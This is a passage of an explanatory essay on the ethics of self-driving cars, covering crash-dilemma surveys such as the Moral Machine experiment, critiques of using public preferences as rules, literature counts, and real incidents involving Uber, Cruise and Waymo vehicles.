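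Research on crash dilemmas also brought rewards that are unusual for academic work. Bonnefon's CV (2023) lists more than 100 press, radio and television interviews, along with venues such as the Science Museum in Britain and the Exploratorium in San Francisco. The first two of the five papers he considers most relevant are about crash dilemmas, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In *Moral Machine*, Rahwan lists papers on the subject alongside press coverage, including two *New York Times* articles about the 2016 paper.

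These rewards can explain why researchers kept working on crash dilemmas, but most came too late to explain why they started. Press coverage fits the dates better, since *The New Yorker*, *Wired* and *The Atlantic* had all published essays on the ethics of self-driving cars before Lin's known talks to carmakers. Philosophers already had the trolley problem, which magazine readers could understand without knowing about sensors or traffic law. Technology companies may also have contributed by showing the cars to the public and giving writers a reason to discuss them.

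### What undisclosed payments could change

Some of the evidence is confidential. Stanford CIS's *Driverless cars must learn to take ethical route* reports that Lin had talked to Daimler, BMW, Tesla and Google but could not reveal what they discussed. He was under similar limits about his work with Ford. Confidential talks are common in business and do not imply that a company told him what to write. But a list of research grants would not normally include consulting fees, travel costs or payments for speaking.

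The argument from timing would be weaker if a carmaker had paid Lin or Marcus before their first essays, or if a company had suggested the subject to a magazine. A contract in which a philosopher agreed to promote crash dilemmas would support the funding claim much more strongly than any known talk or workshop. The origin of Stanford's 2016–19 grant to Lin also matters, since a university can pass on a company's gift under its own name. If Audi's planned partnerships included money for the Moral Machine team, the contrast between charitable and industry funding would be weaker.

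Companies' internal documents could settle some of these points. *The 'snowball effect'* recounts how tobacco lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of industry documents. Similar documents from carmakers might show why the companies invited particular philosophers, what they hoped to gain, and which proposals they turned down. Published funding statements would not record, for example, a carmaker's refusal to pay for research on how its cars divide risk between passengers and cyclists.

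## How public surveys turned crash dilemmas into data

By 2014, essays and talks had made crash dilemmas familiar, but nobody knew how most people would answer them. Surveys supplied figures that journalists could report and other researchers could reuse. The biggest survey was an online game that 2.3 million people played.

### Reader polls on Robohub

In the summer of 2014, the Open Roboethics initiative, a group that studies robot design and policy, ran a series of polls on the website Robohub. One poll, *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?* (2014), dealt with routine driving and asked readers how strictly a self-driving car should keep to the speed limit in a city, and who should be responsible if it got a speeding ticket.

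Two weeks later, the group published the answers to Millar's tunnel case in *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (Robohub, 2014). The poll asked readers to imagine themselves as the passenger. Of about 110 people, 64% wanted the car to drive on and kill the child, and 36% wanted it to swerve and kill the passenger. Almost half found the question easy. When asked who should decide how the car responds, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers, and 12% manufacturers or designers.

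The July poll, Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), used Lin's two motorcyclists and gave readers several ways to avoid choosing between them. Only 12% chose a rider for the car to hit, with 10% choosing the rider without a helmet and 2% the rider with one. Another 45% wanted the car to only brake, 3% wanted it to choose at random, and 30% said it should not be able to detect helmets.

These were tiny polls of robotics enthusiasts, and more than 80% of those who answered the tunnel question were men. But the July result suggested that many people would decline to rank victims if given the option, which the larger surveys that followed mostly did not offer.

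### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

In 2016, Bonnefon and colleagues published six surveys in *Science* about a car that could save pedestrians by sacrificing its own passenger. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

| Survey | People | Question | Main result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger or to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said to sacrifice the passenger |
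| 2 | 451 | What if the sacrifice saves between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Would you buy the car if you were riding with a relative? | Median likelihood of 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among different ways of programming a car? | Sacrificing the passenger to save ten got 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
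| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car that the government had regulated in this way? | Median likelihood of 21, against 59 without the regulation |

Most respondents thought that self-driving cars should minimise deaths and were happy for others to buy such cars, but they wanted a car that would protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to. A law requiring cars to minimise deaths could remove the temptation, but respondents disliked the idea and said it would put them off buying a self-driving car.

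The gap appears in several surveys with different questions, so the wording of any one survey is unlikely to explain it. But people were predicting whether they would buy a product that did not exist, after reading about a crash in which it might kill them. Even the car that protected its passengers scored only 50 in the third survey. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the figures described opinion at the start of a new public issue and might not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also advises against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, which may not reflect the real situation.

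Furey and Hill go further and deny that what is right conflicts with what people will buy. They argue that the respondents never saw certain variants of the trolley problem, and that these variants show that consumers would accept the morally correct programming. This is a philosophical argument about what people ought to conclude, and it doesn't dispute the answers they gave.

### How the Moral Machine built a dilemma

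The *Science* surveys varied one or two things at a time. To compare many at once, the researchers needed far more answers than they could afford to buy, so they built a website that people would want to visit. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, describe how it worked. The site opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Each user saw a session of 13 dilemmas, in all of which a self-driving car's brakes had suddenly failed. The software built the dilemmas as follows:

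1. It made one of the 13 entirely at random.
2. For the other 12, it made two dilemmas on each of six contrasts: men or women, young or elderly, fit or less fit, high or low social status, humans or pets, and more or fewer characters.
3. It filled each side with between one and five characters from a set of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.
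4. It then randomised three more attributes: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Awad and colleagues analysed nine factors, the six contrasts and the three randomised attributes, which together allowed about 26 million different dilemmas. In one, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. Users had to click on one of the two outcomes. The characters appeared as drawings, and users could click a button to read a description of them.

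At the end of a session, the site showed users the character they had spared most often, the one they had sacrificed most often, and how their priorities compared with the average of other users. Users could share this summary with friends, which helped the site spread. By December 2017 it had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. President Barack Obama had discussed such dilemmas in an interview with *Wired* in October 2016.

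### What an effect of 0.49 means

Awad and colleagues summarised the clicks by calculating an average effect for each attribute. For age, it is

effect = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

where each P is the share of such characters that users spared, averaged over all the other attributes. The result was 0.49. In a dilemma about age, one side is young and the other elderly, and users spare exactly one side, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They must therefore be 0.745 and 0.255. In other words, users spared the young in about three dilemmas out of four.

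The average doesn't show how much a preference varies between situations. Suppose that users spared young characters 85% of the time when those characters were crossing legally and 64% when they were jaywalking, and that both situations were equally common. The average would still be 74.5% and the effect 0.49, even though the law clearly mattered. Random assignment only keeps other attributes from distorting the average, as could happen if the young characters were jaywalking more often.

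The effect also does not measure how much more a young life is worth, because all the users who spared the young might have had only a slight preference for doing so. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) make the same point about a survey on kidney transplants in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

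The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Users had a moderate preference for sparing people who were crossing legally, and weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status. Among individual characters, they were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

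With so many answers, the margins of error are negligible; the standard error for age was 0.0008. But a huge sample reduces only random error, and nobody chose these users to represent a wider population. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave personal details, 27% were women, and most users were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, sex, income and education. Only the effect for pedestrians and passengers changed direction or rank. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot show how people who would never play such a game might have answered. Awad and colleagues advised policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

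### Three clusters of countries

For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues put the nine effects on a common scale. They then grouped the countries with a method that starts with each country on its own and repeatedly merges the groups that are most alike. Three large clusters emerged:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern one, with Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
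- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership.

Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster favoured the young, women, fit people and people of high status more strongly than respondents in the other clusters did, and cared less about whether the victims were humans or pets. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its respondents' answers differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49.

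These patterns suggest that the clicks were not random, since random clicks would not correlate with independent measures of culture. They are weaker evidence of what people in any one country want. National samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people, and in a poor country, those who play an English or French online game about self-driving cars may be very different from their neighbours. The preference for sparing the young was also only weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, which does not mean that people there preferred to spare the elderly.

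### A voting rule for cars

The first publication to use the data, by Noothigattu and colleagues including Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, proposed using people's preferences to make decisions rather than describing them. They argued that philosophers have disagreed about the right principles for centuries, so a machine might have to rely on an approximation that society agrees on. They wanted the car to use the public's answers only when there was no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

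The system has four steps. The first is to collect choices between pairs of outcomes, for which they had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. Next, a program estimates what each person cares about. It describes an outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many doctors or dogs survive, and gives each person a weight for every number. The person's score for outcome x is

score(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃

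and the model assumes that

P(person chooses x over z) = Φ(score(x) − score(z))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into about 84%. The program searches for the weights that make the person's choices most likely.

The third step is to average everyone's weights into a single model, because a car about to crash has no time to run a million separate ones. In the last step, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once this single model represents the public, all common voting rules give the same result. Any rule that treats the outcomes alike, and never counts a higher ranking against an outcome, will accept the one with the highest score.

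Averaging voters' weights can still override a majority. For example, three voters might face a choice between a car sparing two adults or one child. Two of the voters give 1.5 points for each life saved and 0.5 extra for a child, so they score the adults at 3 and the child at 2. The third gives 4 points for a child and nothing for anyone else. The average weights are 1 per life and about 1.67 extra for a child, so the adults score 2 and the child scores about 2.67. The car spares the child, although two of the three voters would have spared the adults.

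Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often the shortcut made a difference in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the result, but the individual models could still be inaccurate, because each rested on only about 14 answers on average. In a simulation with invented voters, even 30 answers per voter gave the correct winner only 84.3% of the time. The team reported that later work had improved the predictions by assuming that voters are somewhat alike.

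According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, another weakness of averaging is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences, even without colluding. In the example above, the third voter would win whether they cared about only one thing or just pretended to.

### Equal treatment as a third answer

Noothigattu and colleagues conceded that it might be wrong to consider gender or profession when deciding who lives. Bigman and Gray asked whether the public wanted cars to consider such traits at all. For their main study, they surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They gave one group the usual two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other group could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

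With two options, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% of people choosing to save women. When people could also choose to have the car treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. In another study, 993 Americans compared a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger, with one that also considered age, gender and status. Almost 90% preferred the car that ignored personal features. Bigman and Gray pointed out that a survey that forced people to choose between black and white victims might reveal a racial bias, but that nobody would conclude from it that the public wanted racist cars.

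In a reply in the same journal, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine team objected to the wording of the new option (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). The first two options said whom the car would "kill", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender, fitness and status. But as Awad and colleagues noted, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. On jaywalking, the majority view reversed, with 53.1% now preferring to spare those who obeyed the law.

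Awad and colleagues also had their own unpublished data from 585,531 users. After the 13 dilemmas, these users had adjusted a slider for each attribute to show how much it should count. The middle position meant treating both sides equally.

| Personal feature | Moral Machine dilemmas | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Strongly favoured the young | Favoured the young | About 80% equal (first wording) |
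| Obeying the law | Favoured the lawful | Favoured the lawful | 53.1% favoured the lawful (second wording) |
| Gender | Favoured women | Most often equal | 92.6% equal (second wording) |
| Fitness | Favoured the fit | Most often equal | 88.8% equal (second wording) |
| Social status | Favoured high status | Most often equal | 84.7% equal (second wording) |

Awad and colleagues accepted that the dilemmas and the sliders gave clearly different results for social status, and suggested that the dilemma answers reflected a bias that users would not want a car to act on. For gender and fitness, they said that the slider results confirmed weak preferences. For all three traits, equal treatment was the most common choice when people could ask for it.

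The main disagreement is about age. The sliders don't settle it, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's answers to the dilemmas, and people may not have moved it far enough. But Bigman and Gray's 80% came from the wording that didn't mention killing. Awad and colleagues also argued that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in every dilemma, and that the effect would have disappeared if millions had done so. That is true, but ignoring age would have been hard for someone clicking through cartoons, who would have had to find another reason for each choice.

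### Preferences as norms

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, and the philosopher Hubert Etienne objects to turning such preferences into rules for cars. According to Rigley (2022), Etienne argues in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* that the Moral Machine began as a description of what people believe and then became a basis for automated decisions. He objects that its users were unusually fond of technology and gave their first reactions instead of reasoning. In his words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He says people settle moral questions by debating them, not by voting. He also thinks that a car that makes ethical decisions breaks the chain of responsibility, because it is not a moral agent. He complains, too, that the experiment drew attention away from surveillance and from terrorists who might hack the cars.

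Noothigattu and colleagues had admitted that users might be poorly informed or careless, but thought that much of this noise would cancel out. Averaging does cancel out random mistakes, but not a prejudice that most users share, as they appear to about social status. A better answer is that the method can also be used with voters who are better informed than the Moral Machine's. The same researchers applied it at a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the problem well. Many of them answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

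Etienne's claim that people don't vote on moral questions is too strong, since parliaments vote on abortion and assisted dying. But they usually debate first, and courts can strike down the result. Rigley is most convinced by Etienne's distinction between describing and prescribing, and less by his broader case against self-driving cars, which includes the argument that the money could relieve starvation instead.

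Some of the Moral Machine's creators never meant it to prescribe anything. Bonnefon told the French newspaper Libération (2017) that the team wanted to anticipate public outrage over particular accidents, not to press lawmakers to follow the results. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* explains that even the best moral program does no good if people refuse to use a machine that follows it. Awad and colleagues applied this to Germany's ban on distinctions based on personal features. They warned of a strong backlash on the day a self-driving car sacrifices a child, though they did not say that Germany should drop the ban.

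This defence is largely a concession to the philosopher Paul Dumouchel, who had argued in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* (2019) that the experiment has very little to do with ethics and is essentially a market survey on the social acceptance of a dangerous technology. A carmaker or a regulator might find such a survey useful, but it becomes a problem when people read its results as findings in ethics. The Moral Machine's creators encouraged that reading by describing the three strongest preferences as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics.

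More recent writers look for a middle way. In a 2025 book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that regulators should take account of both the "ivory tower" and what most laypeople think, and that morality is not found in either alone. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, agrees with much of this but adds that nobody in the book speaks for engineers. Taking an engineer's view, he recommends that cars brake by default instead of swerving. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes similar "hybrid" methods, which combine the public's intuitions with expert judgment.

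### Onlookers and passengers

The answers may also depend on where respondents imagine themselves. Moral Machine users viewed the scene from above and had no stake in it. Robohub's readers imagined themselves in the car, and most of them let the child die. In the third of the 2016 surveys, Bonnefon and colleagues found that people judged the sacrifice less moral when they imagined a relative in the car than when they imagined themselves alone, although the average rating stayed above the midpoint. The drop was much larger when people were asked what they would buy.

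Awad and colleagues relied on these results when they decided not to vary the relationship between users and victims. That choice is reasonable for a study of what people think is right. It is less suited to the study's stated purpose of predicting whether people will accept the cars, because the people who buy or ride in a car are not onlookers.

Psychologists are still studying the positions of passenger and onlooker separately, in experiments that keep the two-way choice. In *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models* (2026), respondents imagine being a passenger whose death would save three pedestrians. Some must decide within seven seconds, and others must wait at least a minute before deciding. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), respondents judge as onlookers what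 a human driver or an automated system did, both before and after learning the outcome.

### A dataset that others could reuse

Awad and colleagues made their data public, and people with no particular interest in cars have kept using it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a work on collective decisions, used it to model 137 countries as voters, each with 24 weights estimated from its residents' answers. The experiment presented these voters with 10,000 pairs of outcomes made of random numbers and counted every country equally, whatever its size. In a 2025 laboratory study, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, participants saw the original pictures, answered on gut instinct, and then learned whether an AI had made the same choice. Researchers have also put the dilemmas to language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in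 Large Language Models* (2026).

Such work mostly takes the 2018 results as given instead of checking them, which can carry old problems into new settings. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the Moral Machine's country scores to assess how robots treat people in situations that matter but are not fatal. The scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest:

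| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Many over few | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| High status over low | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of zero means that its preference for saving more people was the weakest of the 117 ranked countries, not that Japanese respondents didn't care how many people were saved. The status scores are more troubling because, six years earlier, Awad and colleagues had reported that users wanted people treated equally regardless of status when given that option.

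The debate over crash dilemmas began before the surveys, since the Robohub polls borrowed their cases from Millar and Lin. Reuse of the survey data helps to explain why it lasted. A researcher who wants to compare moral views across countries can download millions of answers about whom a car should hit, but no dataset of that size covers how much room it should leave a cyclist.

### What users had no way to say

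The Moral Machine's scenarios involved no uncertainty. The car recognised every character correctly, and the chosen group always died. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. As Roff stresses, a real car acts on probabilities. Suppose that braking puts a child at a 20% risk of death, while swerving puts an elderly man at a 60% risk. Someone who wants to minimise the expected loss should swerve only if the child's life counts more than three times as much as the man's. Moral Machine users could say which of the two they would save, but not how strong their preference was.

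Respondents also could not say that the car should have been going more slowly, because speed was not among the nine attributes and the dilemma began when it was too late to change it. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 30 km/h it has only 36% as much energy as at 50 km/h. If the brakes failed, the lower speed might mean injuries instead of deaths.

Users could not blame the manufacturer for the brake failure, ask why the car had no backup system, or say that the car should have detected the fault and not set off. An engineer would probably investigate these issues first after such a crash.

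Finally, users could decline to choose only by leaving the site, and Awad and colleagues did not collect people's reasons for dropping out. Surveys can ask about speed limits and let people leave a crash to chance, as Robohub's small polls had done, but both would have been hard to fit into a game in which every turn ends with a click on one of two pictures.

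## Which questions the literature favoured and which it passed over

Unlike users of the Moral Machine, scholars could choose their own topics, including speed, so counting the topics they chose is a better test of the framing claim.

### 238 articles on the ethics of self-driving cars

The best count comes from Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) at Delft University of Technology, who compared academic articles with company reports in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*. They searched Scopus and Google Scholar for "driverless" and similar terms combined with "ethics" or "moral", and found a few more records in other ways, such as following citations. They collected 720 records, or 396 without duplicates, then dropped 158, including 85 that were not about ethics and 47 with no full text.

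Of the 238 articles left, 195 were theoretical and 43 empirical. More than half mentioned the trolley problem, and most of those were theoretical essays. Martinho and colleagues concluded that the trolley problem dominated the literature and noted that proposals for programming cars to handle extreme situations tended to come from machine ethics.

Articles that attacked the trolley problem and articles that relied on it counted equally as mentions, and several scholars in the sample wanted the field to move on. But the topic still takes up the field's time when even its critics feel obliged to discuss it.

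The count includes only papers that use the word "ethics" or "moral", so it would miss an engineer's paper on following distances that used neither. It is therefore much better evidence of what people called the ethics of self-driving cars than of what they studied. It also stops in 2020 and leaves out machine ethics beyond cars.

The result gives little support to the claim that carmakers' money steered scholars towards crash dilemmas. If it had, the book that the Daimler and Benz Foundation paid for should have discussed them more than the wider literature did. Only one or two of its 32 chapters were mainly about dilemmas. This figure counts main subjects, while the figure for the wider literature counts any mention, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

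### 86 company reports

Martinho and colleagues also collected 86 reports from 29 of the 66 companies that had permits to test self-driving cars in California in June 2020. They checked these for 21 ethical issues taken from a comparison of AI ethics guidelines, first by reading the reports and then by searching for keywords.

More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue. Companies wrote about "edge cases", meaning rare situations that they test in simulation, and about slowing down where the sensors' view is blocked, but none of the reports contained a trolley case. The closest was Nuro's promise to put people before cargo. No company addressed fairness, hidden costs or responsible research funding.

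Carmakers wrote these reports for investors and customers, and could have included crash dilemmas if they valued them as publicity. They did not, perhaps because of the trouble Mercedes-Benz got into over the subject in 2016. Martinho and colleagues warn that companies curate such reports and may exaggerate or understate what they do. Their study also excluded blog posts and web pages, which might disappear later. The reports do not mention research funding, so they cannot help to settle who influenced whom.

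### 48 ethical machines

*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a 2020 survey by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, covers machine ethics beyond cars. It includes only papers that describe a machine with ethics built into it, in enough detail for someone to build it. Eight databases returned 706 results, of which 37 qualified, and following up related work brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines. Martinho and colleagues had found almost five times as many articles on the ethics of cars alone, though most of those were theoretical and would not have qualified.

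Tolmeijer and colleagues included only papers whose main focus was ethical behaviour, not those that only mention ethical considerations while describing a machine. A paper on a medical adviser like the Andersons' MedEthEx fits these criteria, while one on how a car should overtake a cyclist usually would not. This is a sensible way to limit a survey, but it repeats Moor's preference for explicit ethical agents, and a count of machine ethics papers based on it will miss most work on routine conduct.

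The field still had concerns besides cars. Tolmeijer and colleagues list doctors, soldiers and credit assessors alongside drivers as people whose work machines are taking over, and the Swiss defence ministry's centre for drones and robotics paid for part of their survey.

### Testing neglect against real failures

Counting articles cannot show whether scholars missed anything important. One way to find out is to take actual failures of self-driving cars and ask whether studying crash dilemmas would have led scholars to the question that mattered. If not, the next step is to check whether safety engineers, lawyers or transport researchers were studying that question under another name.

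This test has its own bias, because accident reports reveal faults that cause accidents but contain little about privacy or who can afford a ride. A handful of incidents without a dilemma cannot prove that dilemmas never happen.

### Tempe, 2018

Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these data:

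| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software classified her as | Predicted path |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
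| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

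With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or for a very abrupt change in braking. It then held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but the operator got no alert. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would sound an alarm and slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

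A formula for braking gives a rough idea of what this cost:

v² = u² − 2ad

Here u is the speed when braking starts, a the rate of braking, d the distance covered and v the speed at the end. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have slowed it to about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph, by the time it reached her. It actually hit her at 39 mph, with almost five times as much energy. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the real reduction in speed would have been smaller.

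Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which left the operator as the only safeguard. According to Streetsblog USA, company officials said the Volvo's braking was not compatible with the self-driving system at the time. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

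The important decision was how long a car should wait before braking when it is unsure what it has detected. Braking hard for nothing can hurt passengers or cause a rear-end collision, while waiting endangers whoever is in front. This is an ethical choice, but it cannot come up in a scenario where the car already knows who is on the road.

The dilemma literature dealt better with the operator's role. The slow handovers described in Lin's chapter suggest that an operator with one second and no warning has no real chance of taking over in time. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, had gone further. Martinho and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Mica Endsley on the "automation conundrum": the more reliable a system becomes, the less its operator notices what is happening and the less likely the operator is to take over in time.

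### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, gives these times relative to the moment the car hit her:

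- **7.9 seconds before:** The woman entered a crosswalk against the signal. The software predicted that she would be out of the car's lane in time, and the car more than doubled its speed while she crossed the lane.
- **4.8 seconds before:** The software's own predictions for her and for a human-driven Nissan in the next lane were consistent with a collision. It did not consider the possibility that the two might collide.
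- **2.9 seconds before:** The Nissan hit her.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking at once would have avoided her, but the car sped up slightly.
- **Impact:** The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her, and came to a stop in under two seconds.
- **1.83 seconds after:** The car set off again to pull over to the side of the road. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

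The car moved because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed it to get out of the way of traffic after a side impact, which engineers call reaching a "minimal risk condition". Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. It stopped early only because the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

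A crash dilemma ends when the car hits somebody, but in this case the dragging happened after the impact, because the car followed a rule that sounds sensible. Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed a remote worker's approval before it moved. He also points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and this car accelerated. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the design itself was inadequate for the situation. Koopman wrote his paper for a conference on computer safety, where this kind of analysis is routine.

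### What Cruise told regulators

Since June 2021, the road-safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars. The rules in force in 2023 required a report within a day and an update on the tenth day, with a written account of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, agreed in September 2024, records that neither the initial report nor the update mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

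Cruise staff also held a video call with NHTSA the morning after the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they left the dragging out of their spoken summary and then tried to show a video of it, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. They sent NHTSA a copy of the video that day. Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. In a deferred prosecution agreement, it accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

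Before this, Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's conclusion that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Koopman adds that both commissioned reports excluded safety engineering from their scope.

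Cruise paid for an inquiry into itself that left out its parent company's discussions and much of the engineering. This looks more like a sponsorship effect than anything known about research on crash dilemmas does. But nobody has shown that Cruise asked for these limits, and it published the findings, for which prosecutors gave it credit.

Crash dilemmas would not have raised the question of what a company must tell a regulator. Lawyers and officials had dealt with it thoroughly enough to write a reporting rule two years before the crash. Ethicists had given it some attention too, since accountability was one of the better-covered topics in the articles that Martinho and colleagues reviewed. The companies in their sample mostly treated accountability as a matter of liability. BMW, for example, wanted a "black box" in each car to help allocate responsibility between human and machine.

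### School buses, 2025 and 2026

Real self-driving cars have stopped for school buses and then driven on too soon, which is a simpler problem than the one a school bus poses in Lin's cliff-road dilemma.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after a media report about a car in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were being picked up and dropped off. In an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo submitted, describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus and then proceeded while its lights were still flashing or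 its stop arm was out.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's software update was an adequate fix. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

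The law is clear about what a driver should do behind or opposite a stopped school bus, so programming a car to do it required no moral theory. The Austin district had asked the difficult question of whether a company should keep its cars away from schoolchildren until it has shown that a fix works. A pause would burden Waymo and its passengers, while carrying on puts children who are not its customers at risk.

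Waymo also says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). This may well be true, but an average over all pedestrians would not show a particular danger to children boarding a bus.

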